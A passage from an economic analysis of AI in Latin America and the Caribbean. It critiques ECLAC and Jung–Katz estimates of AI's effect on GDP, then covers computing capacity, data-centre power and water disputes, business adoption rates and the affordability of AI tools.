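Jung and Katz conclude that a 1% rise in AI spending is associated with a 0.036% rise in GDP. They multiplied this ratio by each country's growth in AI spending to get the figures below.

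| Country | Starting year | AI spending, start to 2023 (US$ million) | Growth | Estimated effect on GDP (US$ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2021 | 929 to 1,084 | 16.7% | 5,015 |
| Mexico | 2019 | 460 to 656 | 42.5% | 4,995 |
| Argentina | 2020 | 139 to 146 | 5.1% | 237 |
| Peru | 2020 | 71 to 77 | 8.9% | 221 |
| Chile | 2019 | 154 to 163 | 5.8% | 145 |
| Colombia | 2020 | 132 to 136 | 2.9% | 93 |

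The study's summary lists US$5.3 billion each for Brazil and Mexico. The table uses the lower figures from the body of the study, which, unlike the summary's, follow from 0.036%.

The estimates depend heavily on the starting year. AI spending in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Peru was lower in 2023 than in 2019, so Jung and Katz began the calculation later for those countries. For Brazil they chose 2021, when spending was at its lowest in the five years. If they had started in 2019, as they did for Mexico, Brazil's estimated effect would have been slightly negative.

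The 0.036% estimate also contains a calculation error. In the model, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI spending is associated with about 10% more GDP. To convert this into an effect per 1% increase in spending, Jung and Katz expressed the standard deviation as a percentage of the average country's spending, US$4.9 billion. They used 158%, but the correct figure is 258%. They then averaged the result with a much smaller one based on the median country. Correcting the error lowers the estimate to about 0.024% and cuts every effect in the table by a third.

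A bigger problem is that the model links GDP to the dollar amount a country spends on AI, but the table applies a percentage rule from the average country in the sample to countries that spend far less. Mexico's spending rose by US$196 million, or about 1.5% of a standard deviation. Putting that increase directly into the model's result for an average economy gives a gain of about 0.15% of GDP, a tenth of the 1.5% behind the table. The published figure implies that every extra dollar of yearly AI spending in Mexico brought about US$100 of extra GDP, a return that hardly any investment achieves.

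### What the study can show about cause

Even with perfect arithmetic, the data would not establish whether AI spending raises GDP or GDP growth raises AI spending. Removing fixed differences between countries accounts for rich countries spending more on everything, but it does not account for booms. When an economy booms, firms have more money and buy more software, so AI spending and GDP rise together even if the software achieves nothing.

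Jung and Katz tried to solve this with an instrument, something that affects AI spending but has no other connection with GDP. They used the number of AI papers that each country's universities had published in three earlier periods, and still found the effect on skilled workers. But a strong research system can help an economy in many ways besides AI. The counts, as Jung and Katz describe them, also don't vary from year to year within the sample, so they cannot explain the yearly changes in a country's spending, which the method needs them to explain.

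The United States and China also account for most of the differences in spending between countries. The United States alone spent US$76.1 billion in 2023, against US$2.6 billion in all of Latin America. A relationship that depends so heavily on two large spenders may not hold in Peru. Because the data stop in 2023, they cover mostly older kinds of AI and very little of what the far more capable systems of 2026 can do.

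ECLAC's book used an earlier, unpublished estimate by the same economists, which was much higher. It credited AI with US$70.75 billion of output in 17 countries in 2023, or 1.11% of their GDP in an optimistic scenario, and forecast US$565 billion for 2024 to 2030. The two studies measure different things, but they also use different figures for the region's AI spending in 2023. The earlier study's figure was US$11.59 billion, more than four times the later one, because it used a different supplier's data on the revenues of AI companies. Together the studies make a benefit from AI plausible, but neither provides an estimate firm enough to use in a government budget.

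### The lag in spending and skills

The simpler comparisons in Jung and Katz's study are more useful. Latin America produces about 6.3% of global GDP but accounted for only 1.56% of global AI spending in 2023. To match the global ratio of AI spending to GDP, the region would have had to spend US$10.5 billion instead of US$2.6 billion. By the same measure, Brazil spent about a third of what would be proportionate to its GDP, and Argentina about a seventh. The region's total had grown by only 7.3% in four years.

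Low spending isn't necessarily a mistake. A firm without good data or trained staff may be right to wait, and the spending figures don't include free tools. Jung and Katz give education equal weight because they found the gains among skilled workers. The share of people over 25 with higher education is 38% in Chile, 30% in Colombia, 28% in Argentina, 22% in Brazil and Mexico, and 15% in Peru, compared with 65% in Canada and 55% in South Korea. But degrees are a crude measure of skill, since they place Chile ahead of Germany (34%) and Brazil ahead of Italy (21%).

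Expanding higher education takes decades, so Jung and Katz also recommend technology centres as a quicker measure. Each centre would specialise in one industry and help small and medium-sized firms train staff and managers, find good uses for AI and reorganise their work around it. This is the study's most practical proposal, and it would help firms whether their AI was developed in the region or abroad.

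### Digital sovereignty and the choice of suppliers

Where the AI comes from matters more to Llinás. 24 Horas reports that, to him, digital sovereignty means increasing a country's capacity to decide, and he starts with purchasing. A health ministry that buys an AI system to read X-rays, for example, should know where the images will go, what the system will cost after the first contract, and whether the ministry can move its records to another company. If nobody in the ministry can judge the answers, the supplier in effect decides what the ministry needs.

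With a second supplier ready, the ministry can also refuse a price rise. This protects it less if both products run on the same company's model or cloud service, because a failure or price increase there would affect both. A small Caribbean state may also be unable to afford to keep two systems working. Joint purchasing could spread the cost, and Llinás wants the region to cooperate on computing and to speak "with one voice" in international AI forums, despite its ideological differences.

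Llinás says Latin America could even become a power in applications for industries such as farming, one of the links where he wants it to compete. A company that builds software for soybean or coffee growers needs local knowledge of soils, pests and buyers, and its customers are nearby. It can rent the underlying model and doesn't need a chip factory. In August 2026, the commission ECLAC convened on the region's place in the world reached a similar conclusion. Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, and Iván Duque, a former president of Colombia, jointly chaired the commission, which held that the region has strategic assets but needs clear strategies to use them for development.

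But the region's advantage may not lie in the most profitable part of the industry. According to 24 Horas, Llinás regards computing as the part that earns the most. A region that concentrates on applications could do well at them while most of the money goes to the owners of the computers. Applications are also easy to copy, and a general-purpose model may learn to do the same job. A local firm's best protection is what outsiders can't easily get, such as years of field data and the growers' trust.

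### Would buying foreign tools be enough?

A government could accept everything ECLAC says about productivity and still decide just to buy AI as fast as possible, because the potential gain from using it is large. In September 2026 Mathias Cormann, secretary-general of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), said that using AI could raise labour productivity in its Latin American members by 13% to 53% over the next decade, according to ABC Color's *Países latinoamericanos de la OCDE pueden aumentar su productividad* (2026). That is between 1.2% and 4.3% a year, and even the low end would be a great improvement on stagnation.

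Such forecasts vary widely. Jung and Katz cite Goldman Sachs's forecast of a 7% rise in GDP over ten years and the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.71% rise in total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital yields. But none of the predicted gains depends on a country owning the AI it uses.

ECLAC's own figures also support the case for buying AI from abroad. Its 2025 book estimates that 83% of AI's contribution to GDP came from the effects of using it across the economy and only 16% from spending on AI services. Most of the benefit would therefore have stayed in the region even if all that spending had gone abroad. Jung and Katz's later model does not distinguish between foreign and local suppliers.

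Adopting AI takes more time and money than it seems, because a firm such as a furniture maker needs records, skills and better management whoever sells it the software. These make up much of what ECLAC means by ownership. Once a firm has rebuilt its work around one product, the seller can also raise the price and take some of the firm's gains. Discussing the 2026 index, TeleSemana similarly said in *¿Sabías de la paradoja de la IA en América Latina?* (2026) that the region's progress so far will not be enough to prevent technological dependence.

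This reply justifies spending on skills, data and the freedom to change suppliers, but not making firms wait for a Latin American product when a good foreign one is already available. On the evidence so far, a country that had to choose between adopting AI quickly and producing it should adopt it.

### Downloadable models as a way out of dependence

Dependence may also be less of a danger than it was, because firms and ministries can download good models and run them on their own computers. The best of these are some months behind the best closed models, which customers can use only as a service.

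Most businesses can tolerate that delay. If a bank in Lima dislikes its supplier's new prices, it can switch to a downloadable model and keep the copy permanently. It can run the model on its own machines or rent it from any of several hosting companies. The option to switch limits what closed suppliers can charge, even if the bank never uses it. This is close to what Llinás wants from multiple suppliers, and it costs far less than training a national model.

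Yet a downloaded model still needs chips, electricity and engineers, and a small firm that rents all of these still depends on outside suppliers, just different ones. The model also becomes outdated. If its developer stops publishing new versions or attaches stricter terms to them, users would fall further behind every month. Nobody in Latin America controls that decision, since the leading developers are in China and the United States. Downloadable models therefore weaken the case for building a rival to the best systems from scratch, but they make local engineers and computing more valuable, because a country needs both to use the models well.

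### The record of industrial policy

Latin American governments have tried to own a technology before, as when Brazil passed a law in 1984 that reserved its market for small computers for Brazilian companies. Buyers, including firms in other industries, paid well above world prices for machines that lagged behind foreign ones. Brazil ended the policy in the early 1990s. A country that forced its firms to use a national AI model today could repeat the mistake and do more harm, because AI is useful in even more kinds of work.

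ECLAC also argued for local production in the 1950s. Under the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, it supplied much of the intellectual case for import substitution, the policy of protecting local industry so that it could replace foreign goods. Many of the protected industries never became competitive. In ECLAC's defence, the region's trend growth was 5.5% a year between 1951 and 1979, while the policy was in place, and it has not come close to that rate since. But the world economy was also growing quickly then, and the period ended in the debt crisis of the 1980s, so the growth rate doesn't show whether the policy worked.

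Llinás's version avoids the worst of import substitution, which shut out foreign partners and tried to make nearly everything. He asks for several foreign partners and a presence in a few parts of the industry. Brazil also has a good precedent for this. Embrapa, a state agricultural research company founded in 1973, helped adapt soybeans to the country's tropical savanna, and Brazil became one of the world's largest soybean exporters. Unlike the computer law, which gave manufacturers captive customers, Embrapa gave farmers better seeds and methods and let them sell in the world market.

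Technology centres and farming applications could follow Embrapa's example, provided that governments pay for knowledge that many firms can use, let those firms buy whatever works best, and close the centres that don't help. Closing them requires a state that can measure results and end failing programmes even when some people benefit from them. ECLAC says the region's institutions are short of capacity and troubled by corruption, and recommends that countries improve as well as expand their productive development policies. A government with weak agencies would do better to start with the purchasing skills Llinás describes, because it is easier to end a bad contract than to withdraw protection from an industry.

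## Computing capacity and data centres

Computing is the most expensive part of what ECLAC means by ownership. A ministry can improve its contracts by hiring a few good engineers and lawyers, but a leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, becomes outdated within about five years, and needs a building, a power line and a cooling system. Most of the figures behind ECLAC's claim that the region has too few of these chips come from ILIA, and some are easy to misread.

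### What ILIA counts as computing

ILIA's country profile *Ficha Brasil* (2024) puts Brazil's supercomputing capacity at almost ten times the regional average. However, Brazil scored only 35.00 points for cloud services and 8.70 for certified data centres, which held its overall computing score to 37.65.

The 2025 edition added GPUs, and the 2026 edition broadened the measure again. Canal-AR reports 2026 results for GPUs, total processing capacity, memory, and the capacity of general-purpose chips (central processing units, or CPUs). Argentina comes second to Brazil in memory, and its CPU capacity of about 15,000 teraflops gives it the top score per inhabitant. Memory is a sensible addition because chips run a model quickly only if the whole model fits in their memory.

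A teraflop is a trillion calculations a second, but the number of teraflops a chip can reach depends on how precise the calculations are. Weather simulations usually need numbers 64 binary digits (bits) long, while 16 or fewer are enough for AI models. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, reaches about 67 teraflops at 64 bits and almost 1,000 at 16. Two data centres with identical chips could therefore report capacities that differ about fifteenfold if they measure at different precisions.

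The 2025 GPU count covered only research computing centres, so it left out the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent to customers from data centres in the region. Any count of machines inside a country also misses cloud services hosted abroad. A bank in Bogotá can train a model on GPUs it rents in Virginia, but those GPUs aren't included in Colombia's total. Counting only domestic machines makes some sense for an argument about ownership, but it exaggerates the shortage that companies experience.

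### Brazil's 92% and Germany's "29 times"

Brazil has 87.7% of the region's GPUs and 92% of its processing capacity, according to Canal-AR's account of ILIA 2026. The headline of El Español's account, *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026), also gives 92% for processing capacity. If both figures cover only GPUs, the average GPU in Brazil is about 1.6 times as powerful as the average GPU elsewhere in the region.

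The comparison with Germany is less reliable. TeleSemana wrote that Brazil is far below countries such as Germany, "which is 29 times larger", without naming a unit. Canal-AR reported that the five comparison countries have, on average, about 29 times as many GPUs per million people. Canal-AR's version is probably right, because it specifies what the number measures. TeleSemana seems to have applied the group average to Germany alone.

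Brazil has 87.7% of the GPUs in the 20 countries in the index but only about a third of their population. This gives it around 14 times as many GPUs per person as the other 19 countries combined. If the 29-fold gap is an average for the whole region, Brazil trails the comparison countries by a factor of about 11, and the rest of the region trails them by a factor of nearly 160.

ILIA's *Enabling Factors 2025* lists supercomputing capacity of over 121,000 teraflops for Brazil, 8,582 for Argentina and 7,235 for Mexico. Based on these figures, Brazil's share of the total is at most about 88%, but ILIA's website put it above 90%. The website also gave Brazil 17 times the capacity of the country with the least, but 17 is roughly Brazil's ratio to Mexico, which ranked third. More than half of the region had no high-performance computing.

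None of these totals is large by AI industry standards. If ILIA measured capacity at 64-bit precision, as is usual for supercomputers, about 1,800 H100 chips would match the total it counted in Brazil. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train a single model in 2024.

A national total also doesn't show who can use the machines. Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, owns several of the country's most powerful supercomputers and uses them to turn seismic measurements into images of the rock under the seabed. Those machines add little to the computing power available to Brazilian start-ups.

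### Who runs the region's supercomputers

ECLAC's December document on high-performance computing covers the state of the art, the outlook and opportunities for cooperation, according to its title as reproduced by 24 Horas.

Public laboratories run many of the computers available to scientists, and several already belong to a European programme for sharing capacity. According to the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), the programme's partners include CENIA, national computing laboratories in Brazil, Chile and Costa Rica, a Mexican research institute, and the committee that governs Clementina XXI, a supercomputer at Argentina's weather service. The regional networks SCALAC, which links advanced computing centres, and RedCLARA, which connects universities, also take part. The programme aims to share computing time, train staff, develop AI applications and make more use of the BELLA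 data link between Europe and South America.

An earlier project, RISC2, brought together eight European organisations and the main computing centres of Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Uruguay, according to its *White Paper on HPC RDI in LATAM*. The project did not include any Caribbean islands.

Sharing a supercomputer is fairly simple. A researcher in Montevideo sends a program and its data over the network, scheduling software queues the job, and the results come back when the job finishes. This works well for simulating the climate or adapting an existing model, since neither needs an immediate answer.

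Ten small data centres linked in a network cannot train a large AI model as efficiently as one large centre. During training, thousands of chips work on the same model and must combine their results every few seconds or faster. Very fast cables carry this traffic inside one building, but chips split between Santiago and São Paulo would sit idle much of the time. Researchers have found ways to train across distant sites with less communication, though the leading developers still put most of their chips close together. A region that wants to train large models therefore needs to share the cost of one big machine, as European countries did with the LUMI supercomputer in Finland. The joint computing networks that Llinás favours would be the easier form of cooperation.

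National projects continue in the meantime. Brazil plans a R$1 billion supercomputer for its Northeast, in a technology park estimated to cost R$1.8 billion up to 2027, according to Ferreira (2026), in *Soberania Digital*. In Chile, Lenovo became a strategic partner of the national high-performance computing laboratory and is supplying equipment based on AMD chips, as MADBOXPC's *Lenovo fortalece la supercomputación del NLHPC* (2026) reported. Such a partnership gives scientists better machines sooner, but it also gives one supplier an advantage when the laboratory next buys equipment.

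### How much computing training and inference need

Whether the region has enough computing capacity depends on what it wants to do with it. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. Answering a question takes about 2 × N calculations for each token the model produces.

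Llama 3.1, the model Meta trained in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and its training text came to about 15.6 trillion tokens:

- Training: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations
- One answer of 500 tokens: 2 × 405 billion × 500 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations

An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, and one answer takes about a second of one chip's work at that rate. Training the model took about as much computation as producing 94 billion answers.

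Brazil's planned R$1 billion, very roughly US$200 million, would buy a machine with 4,000 chips like these if each chip cost US$50,000, including its share of the networking and storage. Repeating Meta's training would occupy the whole machine for about nine months and produce a model that matches one from 2024. The machine would be better used to adapt existing models for hundreds of research groups.

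Inference takes little computation per answer, but the total grows with use. If 100 million people in the region each asked this model ten questions a day, answering them would occupy about 12,000 chips around the clock, and after three months the total computation would exceed that used for training. A real service would need more chips because demand peaks at busy hours and chips run less efficiently in inference than in training. However, many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which considerably reduces the computation needed.

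Inference is easier for the region than training, which needs the money and the chips at the same time and in the same place. For inference, a company can add a few chips at a time, put them in different cities, or rent them in another country. A question from São Paulo takes about an eighth of a second to travel to Virginia and back, which is hardly noticeable in a chat.

### Is Katz right that the region has enough?

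Katz's view that existing infrastructure will cover the inference expected around 2030 does not necessarily contradict ILIA, because Katz compares the supply of computing with demand, while ILIA compares each country's machines with those of other countries. A region can have far less computing capacity than Germany and still have enough for its customers if they use little AI.

Katz's argument that the region has enough computing capacity depends on the demand forecast, and demand may rise much faster than it did when chatbots were the main use of AI. Companies now use AI agents, programs that work through a long task by themselves. An agent that spends an hour on a firm's accounts can produce hundreds of times as many tokens as a chatbot's reply. If businesses adopt AI as ECLAC wants, the spare capacity could run out before 2030. Katz also called for roadmaps to bring AI into the region's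 value chains, which would use up that capacity sooner.

Still, Katz is probably right about the order of priorities. If local capacity runs short, firms can rent more from abroad, and cloud companies have a strong incentive to build where they see paying customers. A shortage of chips does little to explain why a furniture maker does not use AI, though it explains much better why the region's universities train so few large models.

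The training gap is hard to close because computing power is growing worldwide. If the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide doubled every year, for example, a country that bought the same amount each year would see its share of new sales halve annually. To keep its share, the region would have to buy 16 times as much computing power in 2030 as in 2026.

Better chips would provide part of that increase for the same money, and actual growth may be faster or slower. But a government that buys one supercomputer without a budget to replace it will own an outdated machine within a few years. A smaller machine with guaranteed funding for upgrades would be more useful to researchers.

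### Data centres in Brazil, Chile and Argentina

Most of the new computing capacity in the region will belong to companies. In the 2025 edition of ILIA, Soto and colleagues counted nearly US$200 million of public investment in data centres and more than US$8 billion of private investment announced for the next decade.

The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw. Chile had 166 megawatts in operation, 15% of Latin America's total, according to InvestChile's *Chile hosts 15% of all data centers in Latin America* (2026), which cites the property consultancy JLL. That implies about 1,100 megawatts for Latin America. Sestrem (2026), in *Brasil domina 49% do mercado de data centers na América Latina*, puts Brazil's share at 49%, which would be around 540 megawatts. By comparison, the developer Crusoe planned 1,200 megawatts for a single AI campus in Abilene, Texas. Much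 of Latin America's capacity serves banks, shops and video services instead of AI.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) found a similar gap. Diario Digital's *América Latina y el Caribe solo alberga 4,8 % de infraestructura* (2025) reported that the region has 4.8% of the world's data-centre infrastructure, compared with 38.5% in the United States. The region has 8.8% of the world's people. UNDP expected the regional market to grow roughly 10% a year, from between US$5 billion and US$6 billion in 2023 to about US$10 billion in 2029.

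The companies' own announcements are far more ambitious:

- **Brazil.** In December 2025 TikTok announced more than R$200 billion (about US$38 billion) for a data centre near the port of Pecém, in the north-eastern state of Ceará. The first phase would draw about 300 megawatts, with wind farms supplying the power.
- **Chile.** In May 2025 Amazon Web Services said that it would spend more than US$4 billion on a group of data centres, which it planned to open by the end of 2026.
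- **Argentina.** In October 2025 OpenAI and Sur Energy, an energy company, signed a letter of intent for a site of up to 500 megawatts in Patagonia, at a cost of up to US$25 billion.

The announced sums aren't comparable because some cover only the buildings, while others include the chips and years of replacements and running costs. A letter of intent also doesn't commit anyone to build. Announcements worth tens of billions of dollars show that companies are interested in the region, but megawatts in operation are a better guide to its existing computing capacity.

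### Cheap, clean electricity

Energy is the region's main attraction for these companies. Xinhua's *Brasil busca convertirse en potencia regional de centros de datos* (2026) reports that specialists think Brazil could become one of Latin America's main data-centre hubs, partly because renewables supply so much of its power. *AI Factory*, from IDB Invest, the private-sector arm of the Inter-American Development Bank, also cites Paraguay's surplus electricity from the Itaipú dam and Chile's strong sunlight.

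Cheap electricity saves a data centre little compared with the cost of its AI chips. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so a price four cents per kilowatt-hour lower than elsewhere saves its owner about US$35 million a year. A data centre of that size can hold around 70,000 AI chips worth nearly US$3 billion, which makes the annual saving only about 1% of the cost of the chips. A 10% import tax on the chips would cost the owner more than eight years of those savings.

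This is why Brazil's government offered tax relief. In September 2025 it created Redata, which suspended federal taxes on data-centre equipment. In return, companies had to use clean energy, limit their water use and offer at least a tenth of their capacity to the domestic market. The government created Redata by provisional measure, a decree that lapses unless Congress makes it law.

Many developers most want a large amount of power soon, since a building full of idle chips loses money every day. The region has an advantage in generating power, but that power isn't always available where the data centres are. Most of Chile's data centres are around Santiago, and northern Chile sometimes wastes solar power because the lines to the capital can't carry it all. Solar panels also produce nothing at night, when the chips are still running.

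Brazil's grid planners, by contrast, must work out how many of the proposed projects are likely to be built. *IA devora eletricidade na Ásia e antecipa desafio bilionário para o Redata* (Queiroz, 2026) reported that data centres had requested 38 gigawatts of grid access by September 2026. That is about 70 times the capacity Brazil's data centres seem to have now. The government's energy planners expect the national grid's average load to reach about 115 gigawatts in 2035, or 138 gigawatts if large data centres and hydrogen plants grow quickly.

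As Queiroz points out, the requests are for maximum power, not consumption, and many of the projects may never exist. A developer can also request connections in several places and build in only one. If the grid operator builds lines for every request, other customers could pay for lines that nobody needs. If it builds too few, the serious projects will go elsewhere. Large deposits that developers lose when they withdraw would help identify the serious projects at no cost to the public.

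### Disputes over water

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Evaporating water is often the cheapest way to remove it. This typically takes 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt data centre would use about 4.3 million litres a day. Closed circuits and air cooling need far less water but usually more electricity, so a country with plenty of clean power and little water should prefer them.

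Google's plan for a data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, would have let it pump up to 169 litres a second from the aquifer below, during a drought that had lasted more than a decade. Residents objected, and in 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit because the assessment hadn't properly considered climate change. Google then said it would restart the permit process with an air-cooled design.

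In Ceará, members of the Anacé, an Indigenous people who live near the TikTok site, protested that nobody had properly consulted them and that the project threatened their water. The developers answered that a closed cooling circuit would use little water. That may be true, but it doesn't address the complaint about consultation, and residents can't check it unless the company publishes its water use. Regulators could require water meters and monthly usage figures as a condition of every permit.

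### Who controls the data inside

A country can gain little from a data centre even if it settles its disputes over power and water. Construction employs many people for a year or two, but a finished site needs relatively few, and tax exemptions reduce what the government collects. The chips come from abroad, and the customers are often foreign too. The Ceará project would use wind power to provide computing mainly for customers abroad, and is in an export-processing zone, where Brazil gives tax advantages to firms that sell mainly to other countries.

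Llinás wants to avoid this situation by giving host countries some say over the data. Hosting a server gives them less control than it seems to. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can demand data that a US company controls even if the company stores it in Santiago. Chile's courts can also give orders to a company operating there, so local storage has some value, but it can leave the company facing conflicting demands from the two governments.

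Control over data depends more on contracts and technology than on where the data is stored. A health ministry that encrypts its records and keeps the only keys can store the records in a foreign company's data centre without letting the company read them. This protection is weaker when an AI model processes the records, because the computer normally has to decrypt them first. For the most sensitive data, a ministry would do better to run a downloadable model on machines its own staff manage.

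Llinás's demand can't sensibly cover everything in a data centre. Brazil has good reasons to insist on control of its own public records and on affordable computing for its universities and firms, but none to manage the videos of TikTok users in other countries. A government that claimed the right to inspect those videos would frighten away other customers.

Redata's allocation of a tenth of capacity to the domestic market is a start, but it helps a university only if the university can afford the price. A government could instead ask for a fixed number of GPU-hours a year, at cost, for researchers to share. It will get the best terms if it negotiates before granting the permit, tax exemption and grid connection, because a company has much less reason to agree once it has built the data centre.

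## Use of AI by companies and what access costs

Most companies in Latin America and the Caribbean have no immediate use for more GPUs because they have not adopted AI. ILIA 2026 estimates that 27.6% of large companies, 12.8% of medium-sized companies and 6.8% of small companies use AI, the Jamaica Gleaner reported.

Uruguay comes first in all three groups, and half of its large companies use AI (Oramas Leon, 2026, *Uruguay destaca por incorporación de IA a nivel empresarial*). The index also rates Uruguay highly for its internet coverage, its research and the amount of code its developers produce (Barrios, 2026, *Uruguay integra el grupo de países pioneros en IA*). A strong software industry may explain part of the lead, since software firms usually adopt AI long before builders or restaurants do.

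Uruguay has 3.4 million people and few large companies, so any survey of its large companies is likely to be small. If 100 companies answered and half said yes, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. But even the low end of that range, 40%, would be well above the regional average.

### What counts as using AI

*La difusión de la inteligencia artificial en una economía emergente*, an Inter-American Development Bank study of Colombian firms, describes the available information on AI adoption in the region as very limited. In 2025 the ILIA team predicted missing values from related measures. If it did the same for company adoption in 2026, some countries' rates are also predictions.

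The regional average also depends on how countries are weighted. Brazil and Mexico have more than half the population of the 20 countries, but they would account for only a tenth of the weight in an average that treated every country equally.

Surveys usually count a company as an AI user even if it uses AI very little. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, gives companies a list of AI technologies, such as programs that recognise speech, write text or steer robots, and counts any company that uses at least one. A hotel that uses a chatbot to draft replies to guests therefore counts the same as a bank that checks every loan application with AI.

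An earlier ECLAC study, *Factores determinantes de la adopción de la inteligencia artificial*, also looks at how many uses a company finds for AI and how far it spreads inside the company. ECLAC chose Brazil for that study because the country produces 34% of the region's GDP and has good data on individual companies.

Estimates of AI use by Brazilian companies depend heavily on which companies a survey covers. Cetic.br, a research centre that surveys companies with at least ten employees, found that 13% used AI in 2021 and the same share did in 2023. IBGE, the national statistics office, surveyed only industrial companies with at least 100 workers and found that 16.9% used AI in 2022 and 41.9% in 2024.

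Other figures differ even more. El Español's *La inteligencia artificial despierta en América Latina* (2026) put adoption at 71% of companies, but the article is about the investment fund Hi Ventures, which stands to gain from a booming market. The World Bank's figure for generative AI in the region is 17%, according to Pacheco Pazmiño's *IA avanza en América Latina* (2026).

Surveys that reach companies through technology networks tend to find high adoption. *Startups x AI*, another Inter-American Development Bank study, distributed its questionnaire through organisations that work with start-ups and investors. This is a sensible way to find start-ups, but they aren't representative of ordinary businesses such as hardware shops, so ILIA's lower rates are more believable for the region's businesses as a whole.

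### The rate for all companies

Small companies largely determine the overall rate because there are so many of them. The table applies ILIA's estimates to 1,000 hypothetical companies, divided by size in roughly the same proportions as in the region. It excludes businesses with fewer than ten employees.

| Size | Companies | Share using AI | Companies using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 830 | 6.8% | 56 |
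| Medium-sized | 130 | 12.8% | 17 |
| Large | 40 | 27.6% | 11 |
| All | 1,000 | 8.4% | 84 |

Large companies adopt AI at four times the rate of small ones, but there are too few of them to lift the overall rate far above 6.8%. If every large company in the example adopted AI, the overall rate would be only 11.3%.

Counting workers instead of companies gives a different figure. If large companies employed half of the workers in the example, medium-sized ones a fifth and small ones the rest, 18.4% of workers would have an employer that used AI. This figure is better for judging the effect on the economy, although many of those workers would never use the software themselves.

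The example also leaves out most of the region's businesses. Close to nine in ten registered companies have fewer than ten employees, and millions of street vendors, farmers and repairers have never registered. Including these businesses would probably lower the overall rate to well below 8%.

### How far behind Europe the region is

Eurostat's 2025 survey found that 55% of the EU's large companies used AI, compared with 30% of medium-sized companies and 17% of small ones. On these figures, large companies in Latin America and the Caribbean adopt AI at half the European rate, and smaller ones at about two fifths of it. Uruguay's large companies are close to the European average.

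The comparison is rough because European adoption is rising quickly. The rate for all EU companies with at least ten workers rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. The rate for large EU companies was 41% in 2024, so if ILIA's data date from that year, the rate for the region's large companies was a third lower than the EU's instead of half.

A country's mix of industries also affects its rate of AI use. Information and communication companies in the EU use AI several times as often as construction companies, so a country with many software firms can have a high rate even if its builders and shops use AI no more than those elsewhere.

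ECLAC presented its own comparison in São Paulo on 2 December 2026. 24 Horas gives the study's title as *Adopción de la inteligencia artificial en empresas de América Latina*, with a subtitle that refers to regional and international comparisons. Comparing companies of the same size in the same industry would be most useful to a government, because it would show whether local firms are slow to adopt AI or the country has fewer of the kinds of firm that adopt it early.

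European companies that have considered using AI and decided against it most often cite a lack of expertise. Latin American firms have at least as much reason to cite it, because the region is short of skilled workers.

### Workers who use AI before their employers do

Individuals in the region have taken up AI much faster than companies. Soto and colleagues wrote in the 2025 edition that the region made up 15% to 20% of the world market for AI apps but only 1.12% of AI investment. The gap is large, although the two shares measure different things and a free app requires no investment from its user.

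Peru had the region's highest web traffic to AI platforms in that edition. Its internet users averaged six visits each to AI websites, twice the regional average, according to ILIA's website. Many of those visits could come from students, and others from employees who use chatbots at work without telling anyone.

Company surveys miss some of the AI use that already takes place at work. If an accountant in Lima drafts letters to clients with a free chatbot on her own phone, her firm will still truthfully report that it has not adopted AI.

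The firm gains less from that kind of use than it could. The accountant may finish her letters sooner, but her colleagues don't learn how she did it, and the chatbot has no access to the firm's invoices unless she pastes them in. If she does, she may be sending clients' private data to a foreign company without a contract. A small firm could deal with much of this cheaply by paying for one approved tool and writing a page of rules on what staff may put into it.

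### The cost of getting online

Basic access is no longer the main obstacle for most people. Mobile service reaches 95% of the region's population and 80% use the internet, according to TeleSemana's report on the 2026 index. About 15% of people therefore have a signal where they live but don't go online, three times as many as have no signal. More mobile masts wouldn't help them, but a cheaper phone or data plan might, or somebody to show them what the internet is good for.

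Coverage by 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks in wide use, averages only 28%. This does little to hinder chatbot use, because a written answer is a few kilobytes, which an older 4G network delivers easily. Faster networks matter more for video and for factories with many connected machines.

A fixed connection is more important for a company that wants to move its records online, but it remains expensive. It costs an average of 4.7% of monthly income per person, down from earlier years. The UN's Broadband Commission set a target of no more than 2% for basic broadband, and 17 of the 20 countries in the index (85%) exceed it.

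The measure compares a household's broadband bill with the average income of one person. In a country where that average is US$800 a month, a typical connection would cost US$37.60. A family of four with that average income per person would spend about 1.2% of its total income on the connection, while a family of four living on US$500 a month would spend 7.5%. The regional average therefore understates how affordable broadband is for the middle class and overstates it for the poor.

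### What a paid AI tool costs

The 2026 index added the affordability of paid AI tools. The simplest way to measure this is to divide the monthly price by monthly income per person, as with broadband. An individual subscription to a leading chatbot has commonly cost US$20 a month.

- In Chile, where income per person is roughly US$16,000 a year, or US$1,333 a month, the subscription takes 1.5% of income.
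- In Honduras, where it is roughly US$3,000 a year, or US$250 a month, the same subscription takes 8%.

A Honduran would therefore spend more than five times as large a share of income on the same service. The price would have to fall to US$5 to meet the limit recommended for broadband, which is 2% of income. Some AI companies sell cheaper plans, usually with tighter limits on use or less capable models.

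TeleSemana also links the cost of these tools to wider gender gaps. Where women earn less than men, the same subscription takes a larger share of their income, and women with no income of their own may have to ask someone else to pay.

Whether a company buys AI software depends on wages as well as prices. If a business plan costs US$25 per employee each month, a German employee who costs the company US$5,000 a month has to save 12 minutes of a 40-hour week to cover the subscription, while a Honduran employee who costs US$600 has to save 100 minutes. This is true even if the software works equally well for both, because an hour of the Honduran's time is worth less to the employer. Some of the region's low adoption may therefore be a sensible response to prices set for richer countries.

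This obstacle should shrink as AI becomes able to do longer tasks. A tool that does a day's bookkeeping in ten minutes is worth buying even where bookkeepers' wages are low. But AI agents use more computing than chatbots, and if suppliers charge for each task, a small firm may struggle to predict its bill.

### Does AI make companies more productive?

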